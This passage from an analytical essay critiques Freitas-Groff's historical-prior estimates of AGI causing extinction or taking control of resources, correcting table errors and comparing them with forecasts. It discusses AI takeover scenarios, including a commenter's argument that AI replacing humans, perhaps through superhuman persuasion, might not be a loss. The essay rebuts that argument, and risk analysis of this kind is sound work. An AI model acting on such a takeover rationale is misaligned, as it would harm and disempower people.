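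The essay presents both averages without choosing between them, but they suit different purposes. Freitas-Groff cites a post that recommends the geometric mean for pooling forecasts, as when several people estimate the chance of the same event. The reference classes are more like rival guesses about what kind of event AGI is. Suppose a reader thinks AGI is equally likely to resemble a new species, with a 6.69% chance of extinction, or a known threat, with a chance of about 0.005%. The overall chance is then halfway between them, about 3.3%. The geometric mean is 0.2%, which is too low if there is a one-in-two chance that the true figure is 6.69%. For readers who treat the weights this way, the arithmetic mean of 3.75% is the appropriate estimate.

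### Errors in the tables

The fifty-year tables contain several apparent errors that none of the commenters mentioned. The average given for AI's share of the economy, 30.5%, is impossible, and the stated minimum of 34.3% also looks wrong. The seven shares listed in Freitas-Groff's detailed section range from 52% to 69%, so any weighted average of them must be at least 52%. Their simple average is 58%. If the four groups that bear on AI control of resources had equal weight, using 58% would raise the overall average from 17.5% to 24.5%. The effect should be smaller under Freitas-Groff's weights, which give this group little weight.

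In the row for AI killing eight billion people, the geometric mean of 0.139% is higher than the maximum of 0.104%, which is also impossible. Here the maximum seems to be the error, because it is identical to the ten-year maximum while both averages are five times their ten-year values. Multiplying it by five gives 0.52%, which removes the contradiction. The geometric mean is also higher than the arithmetic mean of 0.072%, but only because of how the essay treats zeros. Nine of the twelve fitted curves gave exactly zero, and the essay replaces those zeros when calculating the geometric mean but not the arithmetic mean.

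A discrepancy in the species group affects the headline estimate more, because that group has the most weight. The group's fifty-year arithmetic mean is 6.69% in the summary and 8.24% in the detailed section. If species had half the total weight, using the higher figure would raise the overall chance of extinction from 3.75% to about 4.5%.

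## Whether the priors were too low or too high, and what they measured

Even if every table were correct, the frequencies could be too high or too low as a starting point for AI. Freitas-Groff considered the likely direction of this error for each group of past cases.

### The author's own verdicts

Freitas-Groff thinks the figures for known extinction threats are probably too low, mainly because an AI can pursue goals. The figures could instead be too high, because the group includes only threats whose scale researchers can estimate from evidence, and nobody has shown in the same way that AI could cause extinction.

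The historical record may also make natural disasters look safer than they are, because nobody would be around to study a history in which one had killed everyone. Freitas-Groff notes that this does not affect every entry in the group. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics, for example, are too recent for it to matter much.

The fifty-year figures for known threats are also an imperfect comparison for AGI because they depend on how often a threat arises as well as how deadly it is, and giant asteroids, for example, are very rare. The essay assumes that superhuman AGI has already arrived, so the fairer comparison is with the chance of extinction once an attack or impact happens. Freitas-Groff also calculated that chance and suggests using it if most of the danger from AGI comes early. It averages 0.12% per event, about 23 times the fifty-year average.

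Freitas-Groff has no strong view on the figures for newly intelligent species but leans towards thinking they are too low, because an AI's absolute level of intelligence should matter as well as its lead over humans, especially if it can improve itself. Humans may get to design AGI, however, which points the other way. The figures also depend on how fast an AI would act. If it acted as fast as its computing power allows, the group's fifty-year average would rise from 6.69% to about 8.9%, the average over a species' whole lifetime.

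Freitas-Groff expects the extinction figures for inventions to be too high and suggests treating them as an upper bound. The formula starts from even odds of extinction and ignores everything else people know, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

Two of these corrections roughly cancel out. With equal weights on the five groups, using the per-event figure for known threats raises the geometric mean from 0.087% to 0.20%, and leaving out inventions then lowers it to 0.10%. The arithmetic mean falls from 2.6% to 2.3%. It depends mostly on the species group, for which Freitas-Groff is least sure whether the estimate is too high or too low.

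### Whether a low number could do harm

One commenter called doom the default outcome and feared that a 1% estimate would tempt people to go ahead. The same commenter wrote that the leaders of AI companies were in a "suicide race" that would probably kill them too.

One of the comment's two claims is that the low numbers are wrong. Starting from the essay's higher average, someone would need evidence that multiplies the odds of doom by about 230 to reach a 90% probability, or by about 28,000 from the lower average. The comment provides far weaker evidence than that.

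The other claim is that low estimates encourage companies to gamble. This could be true even if 1% were the correct estimate, because the people who decide to build AGI would be risking everyone else's lives. But an estimate's effect depends on what its readers believed before. A company leader who had put the risk at 20% might find 4% reassuring, while one who had never taken extinction seriously might find it alarming. The comment contains no evidence about which reaction is more common.

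The gamble also leaves out a company's option to wait and try to make its system safer. Halving a 1% risk of killing eight billion people would save 40 million lives in expectation, so a leader who believed the 1% figure would still have a strong reason to delay if doing so would reduce the risk.

### What AI control of resources means

Another reader was struck by the higher figures for AI control. The reader asked what events people should worry about if humans might lose autonomy over resources and institutions, and whether the work had made Freitas-Groff more concerned about this.

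Freitas-Groff replied that the range of 5% to 60% estimates how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do. If humans decide what those systems do, AI could be extremely important without humans losing their autonomy. The exercise had not really changed Freitas-Groff's level of concern about that loss. Freitas-Groff did not specify in the reply which events to worry about.

This interpretation suits some groups of past cases better than others. One of the figures for governments is the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some country, but a state does not control everything its citizens have. The figures for inventions are probabilities that an invention transforms the world as writing or the Industrial Revolution did, and humans remained in charge after both. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that such a probability is quite different from a share of resources.

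The species figures come closer to measuring a loss of autonomy. For this group, Freitas-Groff set out to measure how much a new species excludes others from resources, and animals have no say in how humans use the land. But the result depends on the resource. Humans use about half of all land, but humans and their domesticated animals make up only 4% of animal biomass in the essay's table and 0.016% of all biomass. For a reader who cares about autonomy, the species average of about 6% is therefore more relevant than the overall average of 16%, which also includes forecasts of how much work AI will do.

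Freitas-Groff roughly guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of humanity's future. The figure was a sort of midpoint between the chance of extinction, which averaged 4%, and the degree of AI influence, which averaged 16%, but there is no particular reason for the answer to be halfway. If extinction counts as a total loss of autonomy, and AI controls 16% of resources on average when humans survive, the 10% figure implies that humans would lose their say over roughly 40% of what AI controls. Someone who expects humans to direct nearly all AI systems should choose a number closer to 4%.

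### An apparent error in the takeover average

The essay's other average for AI control, 26%, looks like a mistake. It is supposed to be a weighted geometric mean of four groups, whose own geometric means are 0.014% for species, 9% for inventions, 29% for governments and corporations, and 56% for AI's share of the economy. Equal weights would give about 5%. Freitas-Groff says species get the most weight, so the result should be even lower. With half the weight on species and the rest shared equally, it would be about 0.7%.

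The essay's estimates for AI's eventual control support the same conclusion. Every group's geometric mean is at least as high for eventual control as for control within fifty years, yet the overall geometric mean for eventual control is 3.3%. If the groups have the same weights in both tables, the eventual figure cannot be 3.3% when the fifty-year figure is 26%.

After the correction, AI control still looks much more likely than extinction, which was the main finding. Even 0.7% is more than twenty times the geometric mean for extinction, 0.032%.

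### Whether extinction would be an existential catastrophe

Freitas-Groff concluded that existential risk should lie between the risk of extinction and the figure for AI control. The upper limit does not follow, because the figure for AI control is an average share of resources and existential risk is a probability. An average of 16% could mean that AI is certain to control 16% of resources, which might harm nobody. It could also mean a 16% chance that AI controls everything and an 84% chance that it controls nothing. If controlling half of all resources were enough to disempower humans permanently, the same average would allow a risk of up to 32%.

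The lower limit seems safer, since extinction is normally one kind of existential catastrophe. But one commenter, who defined existential risk as the risk of a major reduction in the expected value of the future, argued that human extinction might not qualify. Humans have driven many species extinct without endangering the value of the future, so the commenter guessed that if a more powerful AI drove humans extinct, the existential risk would be negligible "on priors".

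The argument depends on total hedonistic utilitarianism, which the commenter strongly endorses. On this theory, the value of the future is total pleasure minus total suffering, no matter who experiences them, so replacing humans would be no loss if their successors were happy enough.

The commenter's argument requires successors that can be happy. If AI systems feel nothing, then under the commenter's own theory a world containing only them would have no value, and human extinction would be an enormous loss. The comment does not discuss whether AI systems would be conscious. People who reject the theory can object more simply that killing people who want to live wrongs them, whatever comes afterwards.

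The commenter thought an AI might avoid killing anyone by providing material abundance and persuading people to have fewer children, so that it never needed to act against their will. But the commenter was imagining superhuman persuasion, and if people could not resist it, their agreement would be little evidence of what they wanted.

The other assumption is that advanced AI would be more altruistic than humans. The commenter supports this by arguing that more intelligent and powerful beings tend to be more able to improve the world, but that doesn't mean they would want to. If instrumental convergence is right, even AI systems that don't care about anyone's welfare would have reasons to acquire resources.

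The history of human-caused extinctions also provides little evidence about what happens to the value of the future when the most powerful species dies out, because those extinctions left that species in place. They were also not painless, unlike the scenario the commenter imagined, in which humans deliberately end a species of great ape by means such as contraception.

Freitas-Groff did not reply to this comment, but wrote in a later forum discussion that the future seemed likely to be good if civilisation survived, though not robustly so, because the historical record was ambiguous. That uncertainty is a reason to care about what kind of future humans create as well as whether they survive, but it does not support the idea that AI successors would do better.

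### How Freitas-Groff's views changed

Freitas-Groff told the reader who had asked about autonomy that the exercise had made AI seem more important and extinction less likely. But Freitas-Groff's final estimates for all these outcomes were higher than the essay's priors. The two statements are compatible because someone who had put the risk of extinction at 15%, for example, might lower it to 10% after seeing a prior of 4%.

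Freitas-Groff said in a reply under the forum post that he believed the risk was higher than 4%, but did not give his final estimates. Because this statement is in a reply, readers can easily mistake 4% for his own estimate.

A more polished version of the essay does not seem to have appeared. Freitas-Groff now works full-time on AI as a program officer at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, focusing on digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences) and on what middle powers can do to govern AI. Freitas-Groff also manages a digital sentience fund, and has described its main goal as making the long-term future go well if AI does not take over. Preventing a takeover is a secondary consideration.

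In a later forum comment, Freitas-Groff gave a probability of more than 50% that AGI's impact will either come more than ten years later or not be that radical. Another comment was about whether an impartial altruist should put AI ahead of causes such as global health. In it, Freitas-Groff wrote that concern about AGI might require "fanaticism", the willingness to act on tiny probabilities of enormous gains, and that this was plausible enough for people to worry about.

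This is consistent with the essay's claim that AI risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging. A 4% chance of extinction is not tiny, though the chance that one more grant or career prevents extinction may be. None of these later comments updates the estimate of extinction risk.

### How the priors compare with forecasts

People who forecast AI extinction directly have given numbers in a similar range to the essay's averages of 0.032% and 3.75%. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) and 3% among AI experts.

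The tournament's deadline was 2100, while the essay's was 2070, which should make the tournament's estimates higher. But its participants also had to allow for the possibility that nobody builds superhuman AGI by 2100, which should make their estimates lower. The essay sets that possibility aside.

A survey of AI researchers comes closer to the essay's question because it also assumes that advanced AI exists. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, respondents gave an average probability of 14% to an "extremely bad" outcome once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey gave human extinction as an example, so the 14% may include other disasters. The 14% is also an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while the tournament figures are medians.

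Unlike the priors, these forecasts could draw on everything people knew about AI. The table shows the factor by which that evidence would have to multiply the odds to get from each of the essay's averages to each forecast. The factors are rough because the questions differ.

| Forecast | Probability | Change in odds from 3.75% | Change in odds from 0.032% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | divided by 10 | multiplied by 12 |
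| AI experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | multiplied by 0.8 | multiplied by 96 |
| AI researchers, "extremely bad" outcome | 14% | multiplied by 4 | multiplied by about 500 |

The AI experts' 3% is close to the essay's higher average of 3.75%, but that does not show that either is correct. If the prior should be 3.75%, the experts' estimate implies that the evidence specific to AI barely changes the risk on balance. If it should be 0.032%, their estimate implies that this evidence makes extinction about a hundred times more likely. The superforecasters' estimate falls between the two averages, so it implies that the evidence lowers the risk if the higher prior is right and raises it if the lower one is.
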